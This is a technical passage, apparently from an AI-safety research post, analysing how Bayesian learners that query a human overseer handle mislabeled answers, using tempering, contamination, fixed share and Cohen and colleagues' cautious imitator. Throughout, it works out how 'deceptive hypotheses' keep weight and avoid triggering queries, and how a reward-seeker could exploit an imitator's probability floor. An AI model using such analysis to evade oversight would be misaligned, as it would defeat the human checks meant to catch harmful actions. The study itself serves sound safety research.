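Bayes' rule stays wrong forever only because the list of hypotheses is infinite. Grünwald and Langford note that with a finite set, the weights eventually concentrate on the best classifier. But an overseen learner may not get enough answers for this to happen. Among a million equally weighted hypotheses, one will typically match the human's answers to about 20 hard questions in a row by luck, which here takes about 33 answers in total. By then the human has contradicted h* about seven times. If the learner estimates a separate error rate for each hypothesis, h* is then about 22 bits behind the lucky guesser, which puts it below a cut-off of one in a million (about 20 bits).

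### SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the same failure in ordinary linear regression. They generated data in which only the first four of up to 50 inputs affected the outcome, and gave a Bayesian learner models that used anywhere from none to all of the inputs. The models assumed equal noise at every data point. In one version of the experiment, this assumption was false because a coin flip decided whether each point was easy, with every input and the outcome exactly zero, or normal, with random inputs and a noisy outcome. They averaged the results over 30 runs and then repeated the experiment with up to 100 inputs.

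When the noise model was correct, ordinary Bayes performed very well, and adding 50 useless inputs made no difference. When half the points were easy, ordinary Bayes put its weight on models with far too many inputs and made bad, overconfident predictions. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed more data with 100 inputs than with 50. The easy points lie exactly where the correct regression line predicts, so an analyst looking for outliers would not suspect them.

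The explanation is an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) describes it as a mixture of models predicting the data better than the best single model does. When complicated models all agree near zero and disagree elsewhere, their mixture has little uncertainty at the easy points near zero and more at the others, which matches the data. The mixture therefore has a high likelihood, although each model in it is poor.

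Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, chooses β from the data as follows.

1. Fix a list of candidates for β. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each candidate, go through the data in order and compute the tempered weights from the earlier answers before looking at the next one.
3. Record the loss of each hypothesis on the next answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer, and average these losses using the weights.
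4. Choose the β with the lowest total.

An ordinary Bayesian would average the probabilities first and then take the logarithm. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight and give the observed answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of 1 bit. SafeBayes averages the two losses, 0.15 and 3.32 bits, which gives 1.74 bits. It therefore penalizes a posterior that spreads its weight over hypotheses that disagree, as the misleading mixture does. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose β by the Bayesian criterion instead, β stayed close to 1 and predictions did not improve.

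SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the noise model was correct and far better when it was wrong. When half the points were easy, it needed about twice as much data for the same accuracy, as expected if the easy points carry almost no information. In a smaller demonstration with polynomials and 100 data points, it chose a β of about 0.4.

The accompanying theorem requires a limit on the ratio of the probabilities that any two hypotheses give an outcome. If the likelihood assumes a 1 percent error rate, that limit is 99. With a deterministic likelihood there is no limit, and SafeBayes cannot start. Whenever the hypotheses disagree and the human replies, some hypothesis gave the reply a probability of zero, so the average loss is infinite for every β above zero.

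### The coarsened posterior

Miller and Dunson reach tempering from a different direction in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015). Ordinary Bayes conditions on the exact data. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the weaker statement that data from the model would lie close to the observed data. If relative entropy (another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures closeness, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

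β = a/(a + t),

where t is the number of answers and a is larger the more the designer trusts the model.

This β shrinks as answers accumulate, so the total evidence never counts for more than *a* answers. With *a* = 50, 50 answers count as 25, and 950 answers count as 47.5. Statisticians use the method for this cap, because a large sample should not produce certainty about a model that is only roughly right.

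The cap means that an overseen learner may never stop asking queries. Suppose a rival differs from h* on one query in 100, the human is always right and η is 1 percent. With a = 50, the odds between the two can shift by at most 50 · 0.01 · 6.6, or 3.3 bits. A rival that starts with the same weight as h* will therefore always have at least a tenth of h*'s weight, and if the cut-off is lower than that, the learner asks every time the two disagree. A deceptive hypothesis that has answered 950 queries correctly loses only about a third of a bit when the human first contradicts it.

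### Choosing β from the data

Most recent work on choosing β concerns problems with a continuous parameter, such as a regression coefficient. *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2023) shows that in large samples a fixed β changes the spread of such a posterior but not its mean. Similarly, if two hypotheses in a finite set have equal prior weights, the one with fewer contradictions has more posterior weight for every β above zero, and tempering changes only how much more.

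In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026), the same three statisticians test five ways of choosing β on a regression with three inputs, one of which the false model leaves out. They use up to 5,000 data points and, in most cases, 1,000 repetitions. SafeBayes and ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation eventually produce a roughly constant β. Under the false model, a Bayesian version of cross-validation gives a β that shrinks roughly as 1/t. Some methods, including a simple split into training and test data, give an infinite β a fixed share of the time.

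They prove that the posterior keeps its usual bell shape around the best-fitting value if β shrinks more slowly than 1/t, and that its mean stays equivalent to that value if β shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. A β proportional to 1/t would not suit an overseen learner because it limits how much evidence can accumulate, as in the coarsened posterior. An infinite β would not suit it either, because all the weight goes to the least contradicted hypotheses, and h* may not be among them after one wrong answer.

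Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, estimate β from separate calibration data, because putting a prior on β and learning it from the same data as everything else is not justified. They also report a result by McLatchie and colleagues that predictions hardly depend on β once the training sample is large, so predictive accuracy cannot then identify the right β. For an overseen learner, the choice of β matters most when few answers have arrived and a wrong one can push h* below the cut-off.

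Other rules choose β to achieve good coverage, the probability that a region containing, for example, 95 percent of the posterior weight includes the best parameter value. Wu and Martin compared four rules and found that one designed for coverage usually achieved it best, although in some of their examples the model was too wrong for any β to help. An overseen learner needs something similar, since h* should be among the hypotheses that still count. But coverage refers to a single sample size, and the learner can lose h* after any answer.

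None of these results carries over directly to a learner that queries the human only when its hypotheses disagree. SafeBayes's theorem and the calibration method of Lee and colleagues assume data drawn independently from one population. An overseen learner's data depend on its weights, and therefore on β. If h* drops out, the learner may never receive the answers that would show β is too high. The queries also over-represent questions on which hypotheses differ, where the human may err more often than usual. A designer could collect suitable calibration data by putting randomly chosen questions to the human whether or not the hypotheses disagree, but this would require extra queries.

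The α/w* bound does not require independent data. It holds for any β fixed in advance whose equivalent error rate η′ is at least the human's error rate on every question. The learner may also switch between several such values. With G values, the chance that h*'s weight ever falls to α under any of them is at most G · α/w*. With 25 values, the designer can restore the original bound by dividing the cut-off α by 25. SafeBayes's list would not qualify if the designer had set η too low, because it includes β = 1.

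### The cost in queries

Tempering does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so it discounts both equally. Each contested query shifts the log-odds by βL bits instead of L, and the average drift toward h* is also multiplied by β. Overcoming a rival's lead therefore takes about 1/β times as many contested queries.

The table assumes a human who errs 1 percent of the time and a learner that sets η to 1 percent. The third column gives the average number of contested queries needed to turn a rival's thousandfold lead into a thousandfold deficit. The last column gives the number of wrong replies after which h* is certain to stay above the cut-off, whenever they occur, if the cut-off is 1/2^20 of h*'s prior weight.

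| β | Equivalent error rate η′ | Contested queries | Wrong replies h* survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 24% | 12 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 31 | 30 |

The guarantee in the last column holds because the total weight before rescaling never exceeds 1, so h* has a weight of at least w* · exp(−λk) after k wrong replies. This guarantee resembles a budget of contradictions, except that h* can regain weight when correct replies contradict its rivals.

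Tempering also protects deceptive hypotheses, as a budget does. At β = 0.1, each can cause about ten times as many contested queries before it falls below the cut-off as it could at β = 1.

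## Epsilon-contamination of the likelihood, the prior and the posterior

Tempering cannot remove the zero from a deterministic likelihood, but contamination can. The idea goes back to Peter Huber, who in 1964 studied how to estimate the center of a distribution when some of the data come from elsewhere. In his model, which Loh sets out in lecture notes on robust statistics, the data follow

F = (1 − c) · F₀ + c · H,

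where F₀ is the distribution the statistician assumes, c is a small share and H can be any distribution at all. Statisticians usually write ε for c, hence the name. For an overseer, the model means that the doctor attends to the question with probability 1 − c and otherwise may type anything.

Loh gives two aims for a method of handling such data. A small departure from F₀ should change the result only slightly, and a larger one should not be catastrophic. The deterministic learner does not meet the first aim, because one wrong answer in a million removes h*.

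A designer can mix a share c of another distribution into the likelihood, the prior or the posterior. These repairs use the same formula but otherwise have little in common. Contaminating the prior, for example, does not stop a likelihood of zero from eliminating a hypothesis.

### Contaminating the likelihood

Here each hypothesis keeps its prediction but gives a little probability to every other reply:

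(1 − c) · P(y | x, h) + c · q(y),

where q is a distribution over replies that the designer chooses. If the hypothesis predicts one answer with certainty, that answer now has likelihood 1 − c + c · q(y), and any other reply has likelihood c · q(y). No weight reaches zero as long as q gives every possible reply some probability.

Jewson points out that the negative log-likelihood grows without limit as the probability of an observation goes to zero, so a single outlier can change the conclusions drastically. Contamination caps that loss at log2(1/(c · q(y))) bits per reply. With two possible answers, a uniform q and c = 0.2, the cap is 3.3 bits.

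For two answers and a uniform q, this is the error-rate model with η = c/2. A doctor who flips a coin in 20 percent of cases and answers correctly in the rest is wrong in 10 percent of all cases, because half the flips give the right answer. Since c cannot exceed 1, η cannot exceed 1/2.

The two models separate when there are more answers. A reply y shifts the odds between a hypothesis that predicted it and one that did not by the factor

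1 + (1 − c)/(c · q(y)).

With c at 10 percent and two possible answers, the factor is 19. If the doctor types the dose freely and q is uniform over 1,000 doses, the factor rises to 9,001, or 13 bits. This calculation is correct if the doctor's slips are random, because a random entry would rarely match a dose that some hypothesis predicted. It is badly wrong if the slips favor one dose.

A non-uniform q can allow for this. The doctor in the earlier example has ten possible doses and types 50 mg in 10 percent of cases where 5 mg is correct. With a uniform q, the α/w* bound applies only once c reaches 56 percent. If q puts 90 percent of its weight on 50 mg and divides the rest evenly among the other nine doses, the bound applies once c is just over 11 percent.

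But q is the same whatever the correct answer is, so it can express that 50 mg is a common slip but not that the doctor adds a zero. Suppose that 50 mg is correct and the doctor drops a zero in 10 percent of cases. The reply "5 mg" is very unlikely under this q, so it favors the hypothesis that predicts 5 mg by a factor of 729. The expected odds of that hypothesis grow by a factor of about 73 at each contested query. To cover both slips, the designer would have to give each correct answer its own q, which means specifying a full table of error rates.

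### Leaving the contamination unspecified

Huber left H unspecified, and a designer can do the same with q. Each hypothesis then predicts a set of distributions. If a hypothesis predicts an answer with certainty before contamination, its set contains every distribution that gives that answer a probability of at least 1 − c.

Within these sets, the reply "50 mg" has a likelihood of at least 1 − c under a hypothesis that predicts 50 mg, and at most c under one that predicts 5 mg. The reply therefore favors the first hypothesis by a factor of at least (1 − c)/c. A cautious learner can use this factor for every contradiction, which gives the same weights as a fixed penalty λ of ln((1 − c)/c). If c is below 1/2, the α/w* bound then holds for any human who errs with probability at most c on every question, however the errors are spread over the wrong answers.

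The unknown part of the human's behavior, q, might always produce the wrong answer. With two possible answers, allowing for this gives the error-rate model with η = c, whereas a uniform q gives η = c/2. If c is 20 percent, each reply counts for a factor of 4 instead of the 9 it would count for under a uniform q.

Wu and colleagues describe a similar set for hypotheses that do not predict with certainty. For each correct answer, the set is a total-variation ball, which contains every distribution of replies within a given radius of a standard distribution for that answer. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of replies.

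A ball of radius c contains every Huber distribution with contamination c. The two sets are identical if the standard distribution puts all its probability on one reply. Otherwise the ball is larger, because it also allows a reply's probability to fall to zero. For example, suppose the standard distribution gives a wrong dose a probability of 0.10. A ball of radius 0.10 includes a distribution that gives this dose zero probability, but every Huber mixture with c = 0.10 gives it at least 0.09.

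The learner can learn from replies only if the sets for different correct answers are separate. Wu and colleagues note that two of these balls are at least γ apart if their centers are at least γ plus twice the radius apart, since each ball extends at most one radius from its center. For hypotheses that predict with certainty, the centers are a distance of 1 apart, which leaves a gap of 1 − 2c. At c = 1/2 the gap is zero, and the human's replies may carry no information.

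The gap can close at a much smaller radius if the standard replies are already noisy. For the doctor described earlier, whose error rates are 10 percent in one direction and 30 percent in the other, the centers are 0.6 apart. If the designer uses a radius of 0.1 because the two rates are uncertain, the gap is 0.4, and a radius of 0.3 eliminates it.

Wu and colleagues prove that with two possible correct answers and N hypotheses, a learner that gets a label in every round makes at most (16 ln N)/g mistakes on average. Here g is the smallest squared distance between the two sets, measured as the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities. For a million hypotheses and the doctor above, a radius of 0.1 raises the bound from 307 mistakes to 691.

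The proof takes from each set the distribution closest to the other set and treats it as the prediction. For hypotheses that predict with certainty, these distributions give the wrong answer probability c, which yields the cautious factor (1 − c)/c. With three or more possible correct answers, no single distribution in a set is closest to all the other sets. The distribution for 5 mg that is closest to the set for 50 mg puts all its errors on 50 mg, while the one closest to the set for 500 mg puts them on 500 mg. This is one reason Wu and colleagues turned to testing hypotheses in pairs.

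### Contaminating the prior

Statisticians concerned with robustness have long paid more attention to the prior than to the likelihood. Jewson explains that the prior is the part of Bayesian analysis that other schools of statistics don't use. He adds that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally cannot correct a wrong likelihood.

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, replace a single prior with a set of priors of the form (1 − c) · w + c · q, where w is the statistician's original prior and q is a contamination. In the broadest version q can be any distribution, and narrower versions restrict its shape. They study how much the posterior probability of a statement varies over the set.

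Contaminating the prior does not restore weight to h* once the overseer gives an answer that has likelihood 0 under h*. The posterior weight of h* is then 0 under every prior in the set, even the one that gives h* all of the contamination.

In the four-hypothesis example with c at 10 percent, the prior weight of the true hypothesis T ranges from 11 to 21 percent. After the wrong answer to question 1, T has zero weight under every prior, B has between 51 and 74 percent, and C has the rest. A designer who looks only at the ranges for B and C may think the learner is still suitably uncertain and miss that it has ruled out the true hypothesis.

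Berger and Berliner also consider picking the prior in the set that makes the data most probable. Here this would make things slightly worse, because the answer to question 1 is most probable under priors that give all the contamination to B and C, the two hypotheses that predicted the human's mistake.

A contaminated prior becomes useful once something else has removed the zero. Let ℓ(h) be the likelihood of all answers so far under h, and let M be the average of these likelihoods under the original prior w. The weight of h is highest if h receives the whole contamination:

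((1 − c) · w(h) + c) · ℓ(h) / ((1 − c) · M + c · ℓ(h)).

It is lowest if the contamination goes to whichever other hypothesis has the highest likelihood, ℓ(g):

(1 − c) · w(h) · ℓ(h) / ((1 − c) · M + c · ℓ(g)).

With η and c both at 10 percent, T's weight after the wrong answer to question 1 ranges from 2.5 to 5.7 percent. Under the original prior it is 3.1 percent, below the 5 percent cut-off. A learner that counts every hypothesis whose highest weight reaches the cut-off would still have asked the human about the next question if only T's prediction had differed from the others.

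The highest weight of h* is its ordinary weight under a prior that gives it (1 − c) · w* + c. This prior weight can replace w* in the α/w* bound, so the chance that h* ever stops counting is less than α/c, however small δ is. But each rival gets the same advantage. If all prior weights are equal, counting by the highest weight keeps exactly the same hypotheses as a lower cut-off on the ordinary weights. The two rules differ only when the prior weights are unequal, and the range then mainly protects hypotheses with low prior weights.

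A less cautious learner could ask only when the priors in the set favor different answers. After question 1, B's weight ranges from 45 to 65 percent. If question 3 came next, only B would predict the answer 1. Some priors would favor that answer and others would not, so the learner would ask. But if only T disagreed with the other hypotheses, every prior would favor their answer over T's by a wide margin, and the learner would act on it. This rule detects doubt about the prior, which helps little if the problem is a mislabeled answer.

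### Mixing the prior back into the posterior

The last option is to let Bayes' rule set weights to zero and then partly undo the update. After each answer, the learner computes the posterior as usual and replaces it with

new weight of h = (1 − c) · posterior(h) + c · w(h).

This is the fixed-share algorithm, which Herbster and Warmuth (1998) designed in *Tracking the Best Expert* for data in which the best hypothesis changes from time to time. They start with equal weights. Koolen and van Erven (2010) give the version for any prior in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, and explain that fixed share is ordinary Bayesian updating for someone who believes that, after each round, the truth has a chance c of being redrawn from the prior.

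For an overseen learner, the true hypothesis does not change, but a mislabeled answer looks the same in the data as a moment when some other hypothesis was true.

The table repeats the four-hypothesis run with a deterministic likelihood and c at 10 percent. The learner asks at every disagreement.

| Question | What happens | Weights of T, A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The learner asks; the human wrongly answers 1 | 0.013, 0.050, 0.625, 0.313 |
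| 2 | A disagrees; the learner asks; the human answers 0 | 0.024, 0.050, 0.617, 0.309 |
| 3 | B disagrees; the learner asks; the human answers 0 | 0.070, 0.168, 0.025, 0.738 |
| 4 and 5 | All agree; the learner answers 0 | 0.070, 0.168, 0.025, 0.738 |
| 6 | C disagrees; the learner asks; the human answers 0 | 0.252, 0.625, 0.111, 0.013 |

On question 1, Bayes' rule reduces T's weight to zero, and the mixing step then restores a tenth of T's prior weight. The three correct answers that follow raise T to 25 percent. A finishes ahead of T only because A had four times T's prior weight and recovered after being eliminated on question 2. If question 2 is asked again and the human answers correctly, A drops to 5 percent and T rises to 62 percent.

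The learner in the table mixes only after an answer. Herbster and Warmuth's algorithm mixes in every round, but it also receives a label in every round. An overseen learner that mixed in every round would move back toward its prior whenever it acted without asking the overseer. With c at 1 percent, its weights would be halfway back to the prior after 69 questions handled this way.

Under fixed share with a deterministic likelihood, each contested query erases the effect of earlier answers. Suppose h* has one rival with the same prior weight and c is 1 percent. After any contested query, the hypothesis that the human supported has 99.5 percent of the weight and the other has 0.5 percent, even if a thousand earlier answers supported the other one.

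Adding an error rate corrects this. With η at 10 percent and c still at 1 percent, the weight of h* settles at about 99.4 percent while the human is right, and one wrong reply lowers it only to about 95 percent. Even if the human gives 50 wrong replies in a row, mixing keeps the weight of h* from falling below 0.5 percent, and three correct replies then bring it back to 82 percent. Without mixing, h* would need 50 correct replies to match its rival's weight.

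### The tracking bound

Herbster and Warmuth compare the learner with a sequence of hypotheses, each of which is in force for one stretch of the data. The measure is log loss, the total number of bits by which the answers surprised the learner. In the form that Koolen and van Erven prove, for N hypotheses with equal prior weights, t answers and j switches between hypotheses, the learner's log loss exceeds that of the best such sequence by at most

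(j + 1) · log2 N + j · log2(1/c) + (t − 1 − j) · log2(1/(1 − c)).

The learner's probability for the observed answers is a sum over all the ways the truth might have switched, so it is at least as large as any single term, and the proof uses just one. In the resulting bound on the excess, choosing a hypothesis at the start of each stretch adds log2 N bits, each switch adds log2(1/c), and each round without a switch adds log2(1/(1 − c)). The best c is j/(t − 1), which gives an excess of the order of j log N + j log(t/j), as Herbster and Warmuth state it.

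An isolated wrong answer requires two switches, one to a hypothesis that predicted it and one back to h*. For a million hypotheses and 1,000 answers, the bound on the learner's total log loss is then about 81 bits. If the learner predicts whichever answer has more weight, it gives the human's label a probability of at most 1/2 each time its prediction differs from that label, which adds at least one bit of loss. Its predictions can therefore differ from the human's labels at most 80 times.

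| Human errors in 1,000 answers | Fixed share, best c | Error rate in the likelihood, best η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 bits | 31 bits |
| 2, far apart | 137 bits | 41 bits |
| 100 in a row, all predicted by one false hypothesis | 81 bits | 489 bits |

Fixed share is less efficient than an error-rate model at handling occasional slips, because it has to find h* again among a million hypotheses after each slip. It does much better against a long, consistent error, such as a doctor working from an outdated dosing chart for a week, because an error-rate model counts each of the hundred answers separately against h*.

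The designer has to choose c without knowing how many switches there will be. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* proposes a method that tunes c automatically. The additional loss is the same as for estimating the bias of a coin, about 5 bits over 1,000 answers, but the memory needed grows with the number of hypotheses times the number of rounds.

If the learner receives answers only to its own queries, the bound covers only those queries. It limits how often the human contradicts the hypotheses that hold most of the weight. It doesn't limit the number of queries, because a query adds almost nothing to the log loss when hypotheses with 99 percent of the weight agree with the human.

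### Mixing in past posteriors

Returning to the prior after each mistake is wasteful when a hypothesis the learner already trusted becomes the best one again. In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) instead mix in the learner's earlier posteriors. They were addressing a problem posed by Yoav Freund, in which the best hypothesis switches back and forth within a small pool.

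In the simplest scheme for mixing past posteriors, the share c goes to the average of all past posteriors, and the learner needs to store only that average. Suppose h* has a prior weight w* of one in a million and an average weight of 0.9 so far, and c is 1 percent. After a wrong answer, ordinary fixed share restores h* to one part in 100 million, while mixing in past posteriors restores it to 0.9 percent.

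The saving also appears in the loss bound. If the same false hypothesis predicts ten isolated errors, the data consist of 21 stretches, and ordinary fixed share uses 20 bits to select a hypothesis for each, or about 419 in total. Selecting a pool of two hypotheses takes 39 bits once, and then one bit per stretch identifies which of the two applies. Bousquet and Warmuth come close to this by giving recent posteriors more weight than old ones, although their bound includes the bits for the switch positions twice.

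A deceptive hypothesis gets the same benefit. If it has agreed with h* for a thousand queries, its past weights are as high as those of h*, relative to their priors. Its first harmful answer eliminates it, but the mixing step then gives it back as much weight, relative to its prior, as it would give h*.

### Eliminated rivals return as well

Ordinary fixed share restores every eliminated hypothesis after each answer, including all the deceptive ones. A learner that asks at any disagreement must therefore ask whenever any two of its original hypotheses differ, however many answers it has already received. If 999 rival hypotheses each differ from all the others in rotation, one per question, the learner asks on every question forever. If the human answers wrongly 1 percent of the time, the learner acts on a wrong answer about once in 100 questions.

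In exchange, the error bound is the strongest possible. After any update, the weight of h* is at least c · w*. With a cut-off of c · δ or less, h* always counts, and the learner never acts wrongly without asking, even if every human answer is wrong. But every other hypothesis with a prior weight of at least δ always counts too, so the answers don't affect when the learner asks.

The designer can end the disagreement only by setting a cut-off above the weight that the mixing restores. If this cut-off is also above c · w*, a wrong answer excludes h* from the count. As with an error rate in the likelihood, h* can then return only through queries that the remaining hypotheses trigger. With a 5 percent cut-off in the run above, T would not have counted after questions 1 and 2, and would have returned after question 3 because B and C happened to differ.

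A cut-off just above c · w(g) does not exclude a deceptive hypothesis g for long, because each further query on which g's answer is correct restores more of its weight. With c at 1 percent, g regains half its prior weight after 69 such queries and 90 percent after about 230, if those queries eliminate little other weight. Excluding g permanently would require a cut-off about as high as g's prior weight, and the designer could then have discarded g before the first question. If h* started with no more weight than g, the same cut-off would have excluded h* too.

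## When to ask if no hypothesis is ever ruled out

If no weight can reach zero, the learner can't wait for all its hypotheses to agree before it stops asking. Even a hypothesis that the human has contradicted a thousand times still makes predictions, so at least one hypothesis will nearly always differ from the rest. The learner therefore needs a cut-off α to decide which hypotheses to consider, and this cut-off can exclude the true hypothesis, just as a zero weight did.

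In the four-hypothesis example with η at 10 percent, the human's wrong answer to question 1 left T with 3.1 percent of the weight. With a 5 percent cut-off, the learner would have ignored T and acted without asking whenever A, B and C shared a wrong answer. With a 1 percent cut-off, it would have asked the human, and a correct reply would have raised T's weight to 22.5 percent.

A lower cut-off also keeps false hypotheses under consideration for longer. The table shows both effects. The last column assumes that the human answers correctly after the first mistake and that each reply contradicts only one of the three rival hypotheses.

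| Cut-off α | Wrong replies to question 1 that T survives | Correct replies needed to push out A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 8 |
| 1% | 1 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 14 |
| 0.01% | 3 | 17 |

The columns rise together because each reply moves the odds by L bits in either direction. Dividing α by (1 − η)/η, which is 9 here, lets the true hypothesis survive one more wrong reply but requires one more contested query for each rival. This adds only three queries with three rivals, but a million with a million rivals.

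### The top set and the smallest probability

Cohen and colleagues' imitator uses a cut-off of this kind. It ranks its models of the human demonstrator by weight. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. After question 1 in the example, the order is B, C, A, T, and their shares of that combined weight are 1, 0.33, 0.13 and 0.03. A 5 percent cut-off (α = 0.05) therefore leaves out only T.

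The top set never holds more than 1/α models. To be included, the nth-heaviest model must weigh at least α times the combined weight of the n heaviest models. That combined weight is at least n times the model's own weight, so n can't exceed 1/α. This keeps the set finite even when the list of models is infinite, but it can exclude the true model before the human has made any mistake. Suppose ten billion models start with equal weights and α is one in 10,000. The top set then holds 10,000 models chosen by an arbitrary tie-break, and the chance that the true model is among them is one in a million. If α is below one in ten billion, the top set includes every model. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w*, the prior weight of the true model, but say they have no general method for estimating w*.

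The models give probabilities instead of definite answers, so the imitator also needs a rule for when they disagree by degree. At each step, it does the following:

1. For each possible action, find the smallest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
2. Take each action with that smallest probability.
3. With the probability left over, let the demonstrator choose the action.

If all the models in the top set agree exactly, the smallest probabilities they give to each action add up to 1 and nothing is left over. If one of them gives an action a probability of zero, the imitator never takes that action unaided.

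The travel agency example shows how cautious this can be. By step 1,000 of the published run, the demonstrator has answered 44 requests for the second client. The best-supported model gives the combination False, True, False, True a probability of 2/9. A rival with about one four-millionth of its weight gives 1/9. With α at 10^−14 the rival still counts, so the imitator picks the combination with probability only 1/9. The probabilities for all 16 combinations, calculated the same way, add up to 10/27. The imitator passes a request from this client to the demonstrator the remaining 63 percent of the time, even though the evidence against every rival is already overwhelming.

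Queries still became rare eventually. Over 20 random seeds, the imitator made an average of 487 queries, give or take 53, in 32,768 steps, and no client ever left the agency. Three steps in eight bring a request, so it made queries on roughly 4 percent of requests.

### The guarantees beside the published run

Write θ for the probability of a query at a given step, and |A| for the number of possible actions. The first theorem of Cohen and colleagues limits the expected sum of the cubes of θ over all steps:

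E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w* + 12).

The second says that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least

1 − α/w*.

In the travel agency example, |A| is 17 (16 combinations and a null action) and w* is 1/531,441. With these values, the second theorem limits the chance of ever losing the true model to about 5 in a billion. The first theorem's limit is about 2 × 10^50 for a sum that can't exceed 32,768 over the run, so it doesn't constrain the 487 queries. It would rule out constant querying only after about 2 × 10^50 steps.

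The bound is so high because it grows with the cube of 1/α, and α has to be smaller than w*. With the factor 24/w*, the bound grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w*. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof would remove it. They suggest starting with a run of consecutive queries and using the resulting weights as the prior. If ten such answers each double the weight of the true model, the bound falls by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion. If each answer excludes only one model out of many, the bound hardly falls.

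The theorem implies that the share of steps with a query goes to zero. If B is the limit on the sum of cubes, the expected number of queries in t steps is at most B^(1/3) · t^(2/3). The total number of queries can still grow without limit, even if B is small. For example, if θ at step t is 1/√t, the cubes add up to less than 3, but the expected number of queries in a million steps is about 2,000 and keeps growing.

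The same B limits the harm the imitator can do. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as long as the true model stays in the top set, an event that would have been sufficiently improbable with the demonstrator in charge stays improbable under the imitator. With the numbers from the travel agency run, "sufficiently improbable" means a probability below about e^(−6 × 10^19). The run went far better than the proofs guarantee, which is encouraging for the algorithm, but the proofs don't give a designer usable figures.

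### The step that a mislabeled answer breaks

In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen gave the reason why the true model is hard to push out: the inverse of its weight does not rise in expectation. The error-rate model relies on the same property for its α/w* bound. Let W be the current weight of h*, and let M(y) be the average probability that all the hypotheses, weighted as they stand, give to the reply y. After the reply y, the inverse weight is

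(1/W) · M(y) / P(y | h*).

The expected value is the sum of the values in each case, weighted by the actual probability that the human gives that reply. If the human gives reply y with probability P(y | h*), this factor cancels the denominator. This leaves 1/W times the sum of M(y), and that sum is at most 1.

The terms no longer cancel if the doctor makes slips that h* doesn't model. Suppose the doctor wrongly types "50 mg" in 1 percent of cases, h* gives that reply a probability of 0.1 percent, and the weighted average over all hypotheses is 20 percent. A single query then multiplies the inverse weight of h* by 2.8 on average. The wrong reply contributes 0.01 · 0.2/0.001 = 2 to this factor, and the correct one contributes 0.99 · 0.8/0.999 = 0.79. If h* gives "50 mg" a probability of zero, the expected inverse weight is infinite.

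Unmodelled slips also mean that none of Cohen and colleagues' theorems apply, because they all assume that the set of models contains the demonstrator's actual behavior. The guarantees about the imitator's actions would be the hardest to restore, because they also require the true model to stay in the top set.

### Why an error rate makes the imitator copy slips

Giving every model an error rate η restores the bound on losing h*, but the imitator then learns to reproduce the overseer's errors. Suppose η is 1 percent and every model in the top set predicts 5 mg, with 50 mg as the only alternative. Each model then gives 5 mg a probability of 0.99 and 50 mg a probability of 0.01. Because the models agree, the smallest probabilities across the top set are also 0.99 and 0.01, which sum to 1 and leave no probability for asking. The imitator therefore never asks, and it prescribes 50 mg once in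 100 cases.

If half the models predict 50 mg instead, the smallest probability is 0.01 for both doses. The imitator then asks in 98 percent of cases and picks a dose by itself in the other 2 percent, and half of those picks are wrong.

The designer can avoid both faults by using the error rate only to update the weights. To choose an action, the learner takes the answer that would be correct under each hypothesis in the top set, with no allowance for slips. It acts if these answers agree and asks if they don't. This is the disagreement-triggered learner of the earlier sections. The α/w* bound still holds because it doesn't depend on how the learner selects its questions. The theorems about resembling the demonstrator no longer apply, since the learner is now supposed to differ from her whenever she slips.

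This requires hypotheses that represent the correct answer separately from the human's reply. A program that only predicts what the doctor will type gives 5 mg a probability of 0.99 and 50 mg a probability of 0.01, but it doesn't identify which one is the slip. The designer could treat the most probable reply as correct, but this fails on any question where a misconception makes the doctor's most frequent answer wrong.

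A floor under every probability causes a further problem if the imitator is the reference for a stronger system. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learners that are penalized for departing from an imitation of trusted humans. It shows that an ordinary Bayesian imitator must give some probability to acts the humans would never choose, and that a reward-seeking learner can exploit this. It proposes the cautious imitator as the reference instead, although that imitator takes too much computation to test yet. If each model allowed for a 1 percent chance of any slip, every act would regain a probability of about 1 percent, and a learner could take a catastrophic one for a penalty of 6.6 bits.

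### What the error rate gives a deceptive hypothesis

With deterministic likelihoods, one correct reply removes a deceptive hypothesis, and Cohen assumed in the discussion that each deceptive model errs once. If the likelihood includes an error rate, an exposed departure lowers the hypothesis's log weight by only L bits, so the hypothesis remains and can depart again.

In the query bound for Kosoy's rule, this mainly lengthens the one-by-one phase, which previously took at most 2m/δ queries. The table assumes a deceptive mass m of 2^−10, a lower limit δ of 2^−20 on w*, a cut-off of δ/100 and deceptive hypotheses that start with the same weight as h*. It counts only correct replies, and each wrong reply that supports a deceptive hypothesis cancels one correct reply.

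| Assumed error rate η | L in bits | Exposures before a deceptive hypothesis stops counting | One-by-one phase, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 2,047 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 3 | 6,100 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 5 | 10,200 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 9 | 18,400 |

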